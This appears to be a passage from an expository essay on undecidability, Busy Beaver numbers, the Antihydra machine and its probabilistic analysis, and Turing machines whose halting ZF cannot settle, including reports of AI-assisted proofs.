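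Polynomial equations have the same asymmetry. Anyone can confirm a whole-number solution by substituting it into the equation, but an unsuccessful search doesn't show that there is no solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable. Their method turns every program into an equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program halts. *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (Koymans and Pagano, 2026) explains that the last step was to describe an exponential function such as 2^n using only polynomial equations. Matiyasevich achieved this by describing the Fibonacci numbers that way. In 2024 Koymans and Pagano extended the result to every "ring of integers", a family of number systems that includes the numbers a+b√2 with a and b whole. Levent Alpöge, Manjul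 Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman proved the same extension independently in 2025. Extending the result was difficult, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Proofs Probe the Limits of Mathematical Truth*, because a larger number system can give an equation extra solutions that don't correspond to any computation. Mathematicians therefore had to find further terms that force the unknowns to be whole numbers.

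The corresponding question about fractions stayed open until 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. *Why should $\mathbb{Z}$ be Diophantine in $\mathbb{Q}$?* (Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux, 2026) describes the proof. *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* (Sun, 2026) shows that the problem remains undecidable for equations with 48 unknowns. In November, *A Diophantine definition of $\mathbb{Z}$ in $\mathbb{Q}$* (Bhargava and Burungale, 2026) proved that a single polynomial equation can distinguish the whole numbers from other fractions, which lets us translate any question about whole-number solutions into one about fractional solutions.

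### More time, more memory and coin flips

The proof puts no limit on the tester's time or memory, so a bigger computer would not get around it. Halting does become decidable if the program under test has limited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n configurations, so within 2^n steps it must either halt or repeat one, and a tester can settle every such case by looking for a repeated configuration. Halting is therefore decidable in principle for real computers, but this is useless in practice because even a million bits, about an eighth of a megabyte, allow a number of configurations that is more than 300,000 digits long.

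Setting a deadline doesn't give us a complete halting test either. The test would run a program for some number of steps that depends on its length, and conclude that it never halts if it is still running at the end. A valid deadline exists for each length when programs start on a blank tape, because only finitely many programs have that length, and among those that halt, one takes the longest. But no program can compute a valid deadline for every length, since that would let us decide whether any program halts on a blank tape, which is also undecidable. The shortest valid deadlines, which are closely related to the Busy Beaver numbers, therefore grow too fast for any computable function to stay above them.

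Tossing fair coins doesn't help a halting tester, even if it only has to give the right answer to each question with probability 2/3. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed that fair coins don't extend what machines can compute. For yes-or-no questions, the reason is simple. An ordinary program can work through all sequences of coin tosses, shortest first, and add up the probabilities of those that lead to each answer. The right answer's total eventually passes 1/2, while the wrong answer's total never exceeds 1/3. If five of the eight sequences of three tosses lead to "halts", for example, that answer already has probability 5/8, so the program can print "halts".

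De Leeuw and colleagues found an exception for biased coins. Suppose the probability of heads is an uncomputable number whose digits encode the answers to halting questions. A machine could estimate the digits by tossing the coin many times, then read off the answers with high probability. The answers come from the coin's bias, and the machine needs many tosses to recover them because each outcome is random.

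### A halting oracle

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing considered a more direct source of uncomputable answers, an "oracle". An oracle machine is an ordinary machine that can also submit questions of a fixed kind and always receives the correct answer. Turing's oracle answered Π2 questions, but logicians now usually start with one that answers halting questions about ordinary programs.

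A halting oracle answers every halting question about ordinary programs, including that N never halts. But it doesn't answer halting questions about machines that use the oracle, and no such machine can answer all of them either. The original proof still works when T and Q can use the oracle. Q does the opposite of whatever T prints about it, so T must print nothing, and Q runs forever. A more powerful oracle could answer halting questions about these machines, but the machines that use it would have an unsolvable halting problem of their own, and so on without end.

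Incompleteness also carries over to oracle machines. Suppose PA is enlarged by taking as axioms all true sentences of the form "program p never halts", where p is an ordinary program. No ordinary machine can recognise these axioms, but an oracle machine can, so it can also check proofs from them. If PA is sound, so is the enlarged theory, and a search through its proofs is a tester for oracle machines. There is therefore an oracle machine that runs forever, although the theory cannot prove that it does. An oracle reasoner who relies on these axioms and the usual rules of proof still faces independent sentences, just as the ordinary deductively closed reasoner did.

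Turing's 1936 paper shows how much a computable halting test would settle, so it may seem strange that an oracle doesn't settle everything. Suppose an ordinary program could test whether any given machine ever prints a 0, and we want to know whether a machine M prints infinitely many 0s.

1. For each number k, make a copy of M that replaces the first k 0s with some other symbol. This copy prints a 0 exactly if M prints more than k of them.
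2. Write a program that tests the copies for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and prints a 0 as soon as it finds a copy that never prints one.
3. M prints infinitely many 0s exactly if this searching program never prints a 0.
4. Apply the test to the searching program.

"M prints infinitely many 0s" is a Π2 claim, and by repeating the procedure we could settle arithmetical sentences of any complexity. All of this relies on step 4. If the test is an ordinary program, so is the searching program that uses it, and the test therefore applies to the searching program. If an oracle supplies the answers instead, the searching program is an oracle machine, which the oracle doesn't cover.

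### Infinitely long computation

In 2000, Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis studied idealised machines that run through steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, then continue after infinitely many steps. At the first step after all the numbered ones, the machine enters a special state and its head returns to the start of the tape. Each square then contains a 0 if it had settled on 0, and a 1 if it had settled on 1 or had kept changing forever.

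Such a machine can easily solve the ordinary halting problem. It simulates p, writes a 1 on a particular square if p halts, and reads that square after infinitely many steps.

The machine can settle Π2 questions in the same way, such as whether p halts on every input. It runs p on 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. Each time p halts, the machine changes the square from 0 to 1 and back. If p halts on every input, the square keeps changing forever, so it contains a 1 at the limit. If p runs forever on some input, the machine never gets past that input, and the square stays at 0 from then on.

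These machines can settle every sentence of arithmetic by continuing through further limits, so a reasoner with this power would need no probabilities for arithmetic. But it would still face questions it couldn't settle, because infinite-time machines have a halting problem too. Given an infinite-time tester that makes no mistakes, we can build an infinite-time machine that does the opposite of whatever the tester prints about it. The machine never halts, even after infinitely many steps, and the tester never detects this.

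### Trial and error

E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam took another approach in separate papers published in 1965. They kept to ordinary machines but judged them by the answers they settle on, as with the limit reasoner. The limit reasoner answers "never halts" until the program stops, then switches to "halts", so the answer it settles on is correct for every program.

While the program is still running, however, the reasoner can never be certain of its answer from this rule alone. Suppose we added a computable signal that marked an answer as final and was never wrong. Printing only the marked answers would give us a halting tester, so by the original proof, there would be a program that runs forever without the signal ever appearing. The reasoner can replace the provisional answer with a proof for some programs, such as the machine that prints 0101…, but for others the answer remains provisional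 forever even though it is correct from the start.

Credences can express this provisional state. For example, the reasoner could have a credence of (n+1)/(n+2) that the program never halts if it is still running after n steps. This is 1/2 at the start and 99% after 98 steps, and it would drop to 0 if the program halted. For each program, these credences approach the truth. But the formula is arbitrary, and it can mislead the reasoner. If a program counts to a trillion and then stops, the reasoner would be almost certain, until the last moment, that it would never stop. A formula that rises more slowly would mislead the reasoner about programs that run longer. If a computable formula reaches 99% for every program that never halts, it must also reach 99% for some program that later halts.

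Trial and error works for halting because "never halts" is a safe default answer. If it is wrong, running the program will eventually show that. Π2 questions have no such default, and provisional answers to them don't always end up correct, even when they can be revised.

To prove this, suppose a guesser takes the text of any program p and prints an endless series of guesses, each "yes" or "no", about whether p halts on every pair of inputs consisting of its own text and a number k. Suppose also that for every p, the guesses eventually settle on the correct answer. Now write a program E that takes a program p and a number k, counting from 1. E runs the guesser on p and halts when the guesser has printed "no" k times. Consider the guesses about E itself:

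- If they settle on "yes", the guesser prints "no" only finitely often, say three times. Then E halts for k = 1, 2 and 3, but not for k = 4, so the correct answer is "no".
- If they settle on "no", the guesser prints "no" infinitely often. Then E halts for every k, so the correct answer is "yes".

The guesser therefore either settles on the wrong answer or never settles.

Turing began in 1936 with a problem that was just as hard, proving that no method determines whether a machine prints infinitely many digits. Hamkins and Nenu point out that every Π2 question reduces to one of this form. A natural rule is to guess "yes" whenever the machine prints another digit and "no" while waiting for the next one. The guesses settle correctly on "no" if the machine prints only finitely many digits, but they alternate forever if it prints infinitely many and keeps pausing between them.

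## Antihydra: a six-state machine that almost certainly never halts

No program can compute a valid deadline for halting programs of every length, but people can look for the best deadline one length at a time. The mathematician Tibor Radó turned this search into a game in 1962. The game involves every Turing machine that has n states and uses only the symbols 0 and 1, each started on a tape full of 0s. S(n), the nth Busy Beaver number, is the number of steps taken by the longest-running machine that halts.

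Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether any n-state machine started this way halts. They would run it for S(n) steps, and if it were still running after that, it would never halt. The first four values of S(n) are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

In practice, we have to work out which n-state machines halt before we can know S(n). To prove that S(4) is 107, we need a four-state machine that halts after 107 steps, which is easy to check, and a proof that every four-state machine still running after 107 steps never halts.

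### The proof for five states

Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for S(4) seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of its value twenty years later, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. No one could find a five-state machine that ran longer before halting, or prove that none existed.

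*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. The result came from an open online project that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most contributors had no academic post. In spring 2024, a contributor known only as mxdys released a complete proof that the proof assistant Coq could check.

There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never use. The proof avoids most of this repetition by adding an instruction to a machine only when the machine reaches a step that has none. That leaves 181,385,789 machines, and the proof determines whether each one halts.

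Programs called deciders handled almost all of these. A typical decider looks for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and is one the machine can't leave in one step. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. The earlier argument about the machine that prints 0101… used such a set, namely all configurations in which the machine is in one of its two states. The set may include many configurations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much easier to describe than the actual run.

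Thirteen machines needed individual proofs because no decider worked on them. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, too many to simulate one by one, before it settles into an endless loop. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports that in July 2026 contributors finished translating the whole result into Lean, a different proof assistant, with help from Anthropic's Claude on all but two of the machines.

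For five-state machines started on a blank tape, then, nobody needs probabilities any more.

### Antihydra's rule

With six states the search runs into Antihydra. Its program has one instruction for each combination of a state and a scanned symbol, except that one of the twelve is missing, and the machine halts if it ever needs the missing one. On 28 June 2024 mxdys reported that the machine behaved erratically. Another contributor, Racheline, soon discovered that it was following a simple rule, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* sets out with a proof. In one convenient version:

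1. Start with the number n = 8 and a counter at 0.
2. If n is even, add 2 to the counter. If n is odd, subtract 1.
3. If the counter is now −1, halt.
4. Otherwise replace n by n plus half of n, rounded down, and go back to step 2.

The counter reaches −1 as soon as the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303. The first odd number is 27, and by then the counter is at 6.

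The tape stores the counter and n as two blocks of 1s separated by a single 0. The left block is as long as the counter, and the right block has n − 4 symbols. The machine reaches n = 90 after 4,841 steps. Each turn takes longer than the last because the machine keeps crossing the right block, which grows by about half each turn.

### A random walk that drifts upwards

Nobody has found a pattern that predicts which numbers are odd and which are even. Suppose a fair coin toss decides it for each number. The counter then goes up by 2 half the time and down by 1 half the time, so it rises by ½ per turn on average. It could still reach −1 through a long run of odd numbers, and we can calculate how likely that is.

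1. Let r be the probability that the counter ever gets one level below where it is now.
2. Half the time, the next number is odd and the counter gets there at once.
3. Otherwise it goes up by 2 and has to come down three levels. It can't skip a level on the way down, so it has to make three separate descents of one level, each with probability r. The probability of all three is r³.
4. So r = ½ + ½r³, which rearranges to (r − 1)(r² + r − 1) = 0. The positive solutions are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.
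5. If r were 1, the counter would be certain to sink below any level at all, which can't happen when it rises on average. So r is (√5 − 1)/2.
6. To get from position a to −1, the counter must come down a + 1 levels. The probability of halting is therefore ((√5 − 1)/2)^(a+1).

The first few turns make a large difference to this estimate.

| Number just counted | Counter | Estimated chance of ever halting |
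|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 61.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 23.6% |
| 12 | 4 | 9.0% |
| 18 | 6 | 3.4% |
| 27 | 5 | 5.6% |
| 40 | 7 | 2.1% |
| 60 | 9 | 0.8% |

On this model, someone who knew the rule but hadn't worked out any parities should have bet that Antihydra would halt. After they had worked out the parities of the first six numbers, the chance of halting was under 1%.

Enthusiasts have since run the rule for 2^38 turns, or about 275 billion, using fast arithmetic on huge numbers. The counter is now above 2^37, which agrees with the average rise of ½ per turn. For a counter that high, the formula gives a probability of ever halting below 10^−28,000,000,000.

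### What the number means when nothing is random

Antihydra's sequence is the same on every run, but the 61.8% has an exact meaning if we vary the starting number.

Among any four consecutive starting numbers, each pattern of two parities occurs exactly once. For example, 8 gives even, even; 9 gives odd, odd; 10 gives even, odd; and 11 gives odd, even. Similarly, each pattern of k parities occurs exactly once among any 2^k consecutive starting numbers, because two starting numbers share their first k parities exactly when they differ by a multiple of 2^k. The share of starting numbers that lead to a halt within k turns therefore equals the share of coin-toss sequences that do, and it approaches 61.8% as k grows.

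Antihydra's program does halt from many nearby starting numbers. It halts at once from every odd number. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 9, 13, 19, with one even number and three odd ones, so the program halts. Starting from 10, the sequence is 10, 15, 22, 33, 49, 73, 109, and the program halts there. Of the starting numbers from 6 to 11, 8 is the only one from which the program is not known to halt.

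The tiny probability has a similar meaning. Among all starting numbers that share Antihydra's first 2^38 parities, the fraction that halt within any given number of further turns is below 10^−28,000,000,000. But Antihydra's starting number, 8, is not a random member of this group. It is the smallest, and small numbers can be special. If the program starts from 0, for example, every later number is also 0, which is even, so it never halts. The coin-toss model would initially have given it a 61.8% chance of halting.

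To apply the proportion to 8, we need another principle. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu discuss one in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). If we know the averages of two quantities and know of no connection between them, we presume that the average of their product equals the product of their averages. For Antihydra, this means giving probability ¼ to two particular future numbers both being odd, and ⅛ to three all being odd. The presumption is a default, so anyone who discovers a connection should revise the estimate.

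One reason to accept the presumption is that it works. Mathematicians often use it to estimate how many primes of a given kind there are, and the estimates are usually good. It also does well on machines like Antihydra. Whether Space Needle, another undecided six-state machine, halts depends on whether a certain growing sequence ever reaches a power of 2. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) describes a calculation of the sequence's first 100 million terms. If divisibility by 2 behaved like coin tosses, the term with the most factors of 2 should have about 26, and the actual maximum was 25.

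Antihydra can halt only if odd numbers become much more common than even ones. A person who gives it a 10% chance of halting is in effect betting on this, though they have found nothing in the rule to suggest it.

But the independence assumption can fail badly when numbers have hidden structure. For example, Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that two positive cubes never add up to another cube, yet treating their sums as random numbers predicts infinitely many solutions. There are roughly M² pairs of numbers of size about M, and a random number as large as M³ has a chance of roughly 1/M² of being a cube, so we should expect about the same number of solutions each time M doubles. The prediction fails because the algebra of cubes rules out every solution.

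Christiano, Neyman and Xu don't have a general method for avoiding such mistakes. They list properties that a formal procedure for making these estimates should have, and say no existing candidate has them all. Their main open problem is to find a procedure that accepts the good arguments of this kind without accepting spurious ones.

Any hidden structure that brought Antihydra's counter down from above 2^37 would have to produce a stretch of more than 137 billion turns in which odd numbers outnumbered even ones by over two to one. There has been no sign of such a bias. Skelet #1 shows that a machine can behave chaotically for a very long time and then settle into a regular pattern, although in its case the pattern keeps it running.

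The chance of halting is 10^−28,000,000,000 *if the coin-toss model is right*, but a sensible credence must also allow for the model being wrong. If someone thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that an overlooked pattern will eventually bring the counter down and halt the machine, their credence that Antihydra halts should be about one in a billion, because the coin-toss probability adds almost nothing. Further simulation can still test the model, but it can't raise anyone's confidence to the level implied by the formula.

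To prove that Antihydra never halts, it would be enough to show that odd numbers never outnumber even ones by more than two to one. This is much weaker than showing that the parities are random, but it is still beyond current methods. BusyBeaverWiki explains the difficulty by rewriting the sequence so that the number after k turns is found by rounding K × (3/2)^k down and adding one, where K is a constant, about 7.86. Whether Antihydra halts therefore depends on where the results of repeatedly multiplying by 3/2 fall between whole numbers. In a famous question about this from 1968, Kurt Mahler asked whether there is any positive number ξ for which the fractional part of ξ × (3/2)^k is below ½ for every k, and that is still open too.

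### Evidence from running time

Another kind of estimate ignores what the program does and considers only how long it has been running. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008), Cristian Calude and Michael Stay assume a computable probability distribution over running times. They then show how to compute, for any chosen probability, such as one in a million, a time T after which a random program of a given length that is still running has less than that probability of ever halting.

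Unlike the random-walk estimate, this works for a program that nobody understands. Its weakness is the assumed distribution, which has much the same effect as the arbitrary formula (n+1)/(n+2) had for the limit reasoner. Halting programs can run far longer than any computable distribution would lead us to expect.

A six-state machine can run for an enormous number of steps and still halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the current record, which mxdys set in June 2025 with a machine that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The number 10↑↑10↑↑8 is a tower of 10↑↑8 tens, and the record exceeds a tower of 10↑↑10↑↑8 tens. People have followed Antihydra for 2^38 turns, which correspond to a number of machine steps with about 97 billion digits. That number is less than a tower of four tens, so running time alone gives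 little reason to think Antihydra never halts.

For an old conjecture of George Pólya's, running time and the coin-toss model give opposite estimates of whether a program halts. Give each whole number a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) and −1 if it has an odd number, and keep a running total. Pólya suggested in 1919 that the total never rises above zero after the first number. A program looking for an exception would check more than 900 million numbers without finding one, and by then its running time would give us strong reason to think that it never halts. It halts at 906,150,257. The coin-toss model correctly predicts that it will halt, because a walk with equal steps up and down is certain to get above zero eventually, although the model would have led us to expect an exception much sooner.

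Both methods imply that Antihydra will probably never halt. The random-walk estimate deserves more weight because it uses the rule, so it can distinguish Antihydra from a machine that runs just as long and then stops.

### The search among six-state machines

Finding S(6) requires settling Antihydra and every other undecided six-state machine. The August issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that the number of undecided machines fell below 1,000 on 31 August, with equivalent machines counted as one. By 30 September it was down to 797. The September issue attributes much of the recent progress to AI.

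Some of the machines that leave the list do halt. In August contributors showed that at least seven of them halt, four by simulating them to the end with accelerated methods. The difficulty of deciding a machine is therefore not much evidence about whether it halts.

For some machines, the best anyone can do at present is find a rule like Antihydra's. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge that finds such rules automatically. The system started with an earlier list of 1,094 undecided six-state machines. It runs each machine for five million steps and looks for tape arrangements that recur with different block lengths. A Gemini model then proposes a rule for how the lengths change, written as a short program, and tests it. If the rule passes every test, the system tries to prove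 it in Lean.

Dos Santos and colleagues use Antihydra to show why the testing matters. A rule based only on the machine's ordinary run would cover what happens when n is even and when n is odd, but not when the machine halts, because it has never halted in that run. The model can find the missing case by starting Antihydra on a tape that the run hasn't reached, with an empty left block and an odd number of 1s on the right, and watching it halt.

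The system found and proved exact rules for eleven machines that nobody had analysed before. Seven of these results came from a second round with a newer Gemini model. Each proof shows that the machine halts if and only if its rule reaches a halting case. Nobody knows whether any of the eleven rules ever does, so whether each machine halts is now an open question about arithmetic.

Enthusiasts call such a machine a "Cryptid" if it reduces to a mathematical problem that seems very hard. Dos Santos and colleagues use a broader definition that requires only a compact exact rule and an open halting question, and they let the community decide whether their eleven machines qualify. Nobody has tried very hard to solve these machines yet, so some may turn out to be easy. Antihydra has had much more attention, and BusyBeaverWiki still listed it as unsolved in late October 2026.

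### Open problems and unprovable ones

John Conway showed in 1972 that no algorithm can decide, for all rules in a broad class like Antihydra's, whether a sequence that starts from a given number ever reaches 1. His theorem is about the whole infinite class and doesn't make the behavior of any particular rule unprovable, so a proof that Antihydra never halts may still exist.

The Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the zeros of a function that controls how the primes are distributed, shows how quickly an open question can close. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false, and in September 2026 Joseph Shunia described one with 120 states. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether either machine would halt, or whether ZFC could settle the question.

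On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis. Alpöge had developed the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checks confirmed that the theorem was the original hypothesis and that the proof relied on no extra assumptions. So both machines run forever. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

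The presumption of independence had supported the correct conclusion here. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that Pólya's running total up to N grows more slowly than N raised to any power above ½. A total of fair coin tosses behaves like this with probability 1. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so the proof changed a high credence into certainty, much as calculating a digit of pi does. But Lean's rules are at least as strong as ZFC, so the proof alone doesn't show whether PA can prove the hypothesis.

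Like the claim that Antihydra never halts, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is still unproven but supported by a probabilistic argument. A 25-state machine halts if and only if the conjecture is false, and a Lean proof confirms that the machine works as intended. Computers have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18. If numbers near N were prime independently with probability 1/ln N, an even number near 4 × 10^18 would be the sum of two primes in about 10^15 ways, and the chance that some larger even number was not the sum of two primes would be below 10^−400,000,000,000,000.

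凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a proof by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture. In this version, the two numbers that add up to an even number need not be prime, but each must have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, so 20 = 8 + 12 qualifies. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved this for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming a general form of the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof, which Lean has checked, covers every even number above 2 without that assumption. The original conjecture was still open when the report appeared in late September.

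There are three possibilities for Antihydra. It may halt, in which case PA proves that it halts. It may run forever and PA may prove that it does, or it may run forever without PA being able to prove it. The random walk makes the first possibility very unlikely but doesn't help us choose between the other two, because the counter would rise in the same way in both. There are machines with many more states whose behaviour even ZF can't settle if ZF is consistent, but no one has shown this for a six-state machine. A deductively closed reasoner with the axioms of PA would need a probability for Antihydra only in the third case, and an oracle reasoner wouldn't need one at all.

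## A machine that searches set theory for a contradiction

A proof that Antihydra never halts may exist but be hard to find. For another machine, Z, we know that ZF cannot prove that it never halts unless ZF is inconsistent. Z lists the proofs in ZF one after another and halts if it reaches a proof of 0 = 1. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, so Z halts if and only if ZF is inconsistent.

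"Z never halts" is therefore equivalent to the claim that ZF is consistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe this, but they can't have learnt it from a proof in ZF. What credence should a reasoner give the claim if it has only the axioms of ZF to reason from?

### From 7,910 states to 215

Z starts on a blank tape, so its states have to encode the axioms of ZF, the rules of logic and the procedure for listing proofs. In 2016, Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* announced the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF can't settle. The student Adam Yedidia had built the machine, which was soon down to 7,910 states. It tested a combinatorial statement by the logician Harvey Friedman rather than searching for contradictions directly. The statement's link to set theory rests on a result whose proof Friedman hasn't published. The same month, Stefan O'Rear built a machine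 that does search ZF's proofs, and got it down to 748 states.

O'Rear wrote the search in a small programming language, and a compiler turned the program into states. Riebel (2023), in *The Undecidability of BB(748)*, describes the design. The machine stores formulas as numbers and relies on a "pairing function", which packs two numbers into one in a way that lets the machine recover both. By reworking this function and the definitions of the formulas, Riebel saved three states. These are the main records since O'Rear's, from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*:

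| States | Date | Builder | Machine-checked proof listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | no |
| 745 | 2023 | Johannes Riebel | no |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | no |
| 549 | July 2025 | Andrew Wade | no |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | no |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | no |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | yes |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | yes |
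| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | yes |

People still cite other figures. In 2025 Blanchard and colleagues gave 636, and mentioned 432 as pending verification. In September 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026) gave 549 in a post on the social network Mathstodon, a year after Wade had improved on it. Nobody had found a mistake in the 432-state machine. Ligocki and House, two Busy Beaver researchers, corresponded about it, and Ligocki thought it about as believable as Riebel's 745-state machine because, to Ligocki's knowledge, nobody had formally verified either. The 215-state machine is smaller than any of these, and better supported because it comes with a formalisation in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

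The machines of O'Rear, Riebel and Wade search a slightly weaker theory, ZF without the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves. House explains why a machine that halts exactly if this weaker theory is inconsistent also tests ZF and ZFC. Inside the weaker theory we can define a collection of sets built up in stages from the empty set, and prove that every axiom of ZF is true of them. If someone found a contradiction in ZF, they could rewrite each line of the proof as a claim about these sets and get a contradiction in the weaker theory. A similar translation turns a contradiction in ZFC into one in ZF.

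An even smaller machine appeared in November 2026, but it tests a different theory. New Foundations, which the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937, allows a set of all sets. According to a newsletter item that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted, a contributor used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts exactly if New Foundations is inconsistent. We know that it never halts, because Holmes and Sky Wilshaw proved New Foundations consistent, and Wilshaw verified the proof in Lean. *Some context for the recent proof of the consistency of Quine’s set* (Holmes, 2026) gives the background. The machine came with a different Lean argument, which shows that New Foundations is no stronger than a version of type theory that ZF can prove consistent. ZF can therefore prove that the machine runs forever, so the record for ZF stays at 215 states. PA can't prove that the machine runs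 forever, because New Foundations is stronger than PA.

If ZF is consistent, it can't prove the value of S(215), the longest run of any halting machine with 215 states. If it proved that the value was b, it could also prove that Z was still running after b steps, and so that Z never halts. BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with noticing that even PA could prove ZF consistent if it had the true value of S(215) as an extra axiom. ZF can prove the value of S(5), so the first value it can't prove is somewhere from S(6) to S(215). Aaronson conjectured that ZF can't prove the value of S(20) and that PA can't prove the value of S(10). After the six-state record jumped, he wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he thought estimates of where independence begins should come down.

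### Gödel's sentence and Rosser's

Gödel numbered formulas so that a theory of numbers could prove things about its own proofs. If the symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 2, for example, the formula 0=0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. Proofs get numbers in the same way. "This is a proof of that formula" then becomes a claim about two numbers. A routine calculation can check the claim, so ZF proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false.

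In terms of programs, Gödel's sentence is the statement "K never halts". K is a machine that searches for a proof of that sentence in ZF and halts if it finds one. Such a machine can exist because a program can use its own text, and bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes one.

If ZF proved that K runs forever, K would halt, as with the program N built earlier from a halting tester. ZF would then also prove that K halts, which is a contradiction. So if ZF is consistent, K runs forever, but ZF can't prove that it does.

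This is half of the first incompleteness theorem. The other half is that ZF doesn't prove "K halts" either, which consistency alone doesn't guarantee. ZF might prove that K halts after some number of steps, and also prove that K doesn't halt after 0 steps, or 1, or 2, and so on for every number. No two of these theorems contradict each other. Gödel ruled this out by assuming the theory is "ω-consistent", which means it never does this for any property of numbers.

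Rosser needed to assume only consistency because he used a different sentence, R. It is equivalent to "for every proof of R, there is a smaller-numbered proof of R's denial".

N used the same device, since it acted on whichever of two theorems it found first, and the same reasoning applies. If ZF were consistent and proved either R or its negation, it could also prove, by checking the finitely many earlier proofs, that none of them proved the other. From that, ZF could derive the other statement too, so it would be inconsistent.

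### The second theorem

K is an artificial machine, and nobody would care about it for its own sake. Gödel's second theorem extends the result to Z.

1. The argument above shows that if K halts, ZF is inconsistent.
2. It uses only simple facts about finite runs and finite proofs, so ZF can carry it out. ZF therefore proves "if ZF is consistent, K never halts".
3. ZF also proves that Z halts exactly if ZF is inconsistent, because this follows from the way Z works. So ZF proves "if Z never halts, K never halts".
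4. If ZF also proved "Z never halts", it would prove "K never halts".
5. A consistent ZF doesn't prove "K never halts", so it doesn't prove "Z never halts".

Most of the work is in step 2. ZF has to prove, as a general statement, that every halting run has a proof in ZF, and verifying each run separately isn't enough. Gödel only outlined this part, and David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the details in 1939.

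Riebel instead uses a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Löb showed that if ZF proves "if ZF proves X, then X", then ZF proves X. Let X be 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if ZF proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "ZF doesn't prove 0 = 1", which means that ZF is consistent. So if ZF proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

As with K, consistency alone doesn't rule out ZF proving the false sentence "Z halts". To conclude that "Z never halts" is independent, we also have to assume that ZF never proves that a program halts when it doesn't. People who think ZF is consistent usually believe this too.

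### Halting after a non-standard number of steps

If ZF is consistent, then ZF with "Z halts" added as an axiom is also consistent. Otherwise ZF would prove "Z never halts", which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Gödel had shown in 1929 that every consistent theory of this kind has a model, a structure in which all its axioms are true. So ZF has a model in which Z halts, even though Z really runs forever.

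In this model Z halts after t steps, where t is one of the objects that count as whole numbers there. But t can't be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because for each of them ZF proves that Z hasn't halted after that many steps. So t has to come after all of them, and logicians call such an object a non-standard number.

Riebel gives a simple example for a weak theory of arithmetic that has no induction. Take a new symbol ♢ and consider expressions such as 3♢ + 2, which we add and multiply like ordinary polynomials. They satisfy all the axioms of the weak theory, although nobody could reach ♢ by counting up from 0. Induction rules out this example, because PA proves that every number except 0 has a number just before it, and ♢ doesn't. But PA has non-standard models too:

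1. Add to PA a name t and the axioms t > 0, t > 1, t > 2, and so on without end.
2. A proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it would use only some of the new axioms, say those up to t > 1000.
3. The ordinary numbers satisfy all of those if t is 1001, so there is no contradiction.
4. The whole theory is therefore consistent and has a model, in which t is greater than every ordinary number.

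In that model, t − n is also non-standard for every ordinary number n.

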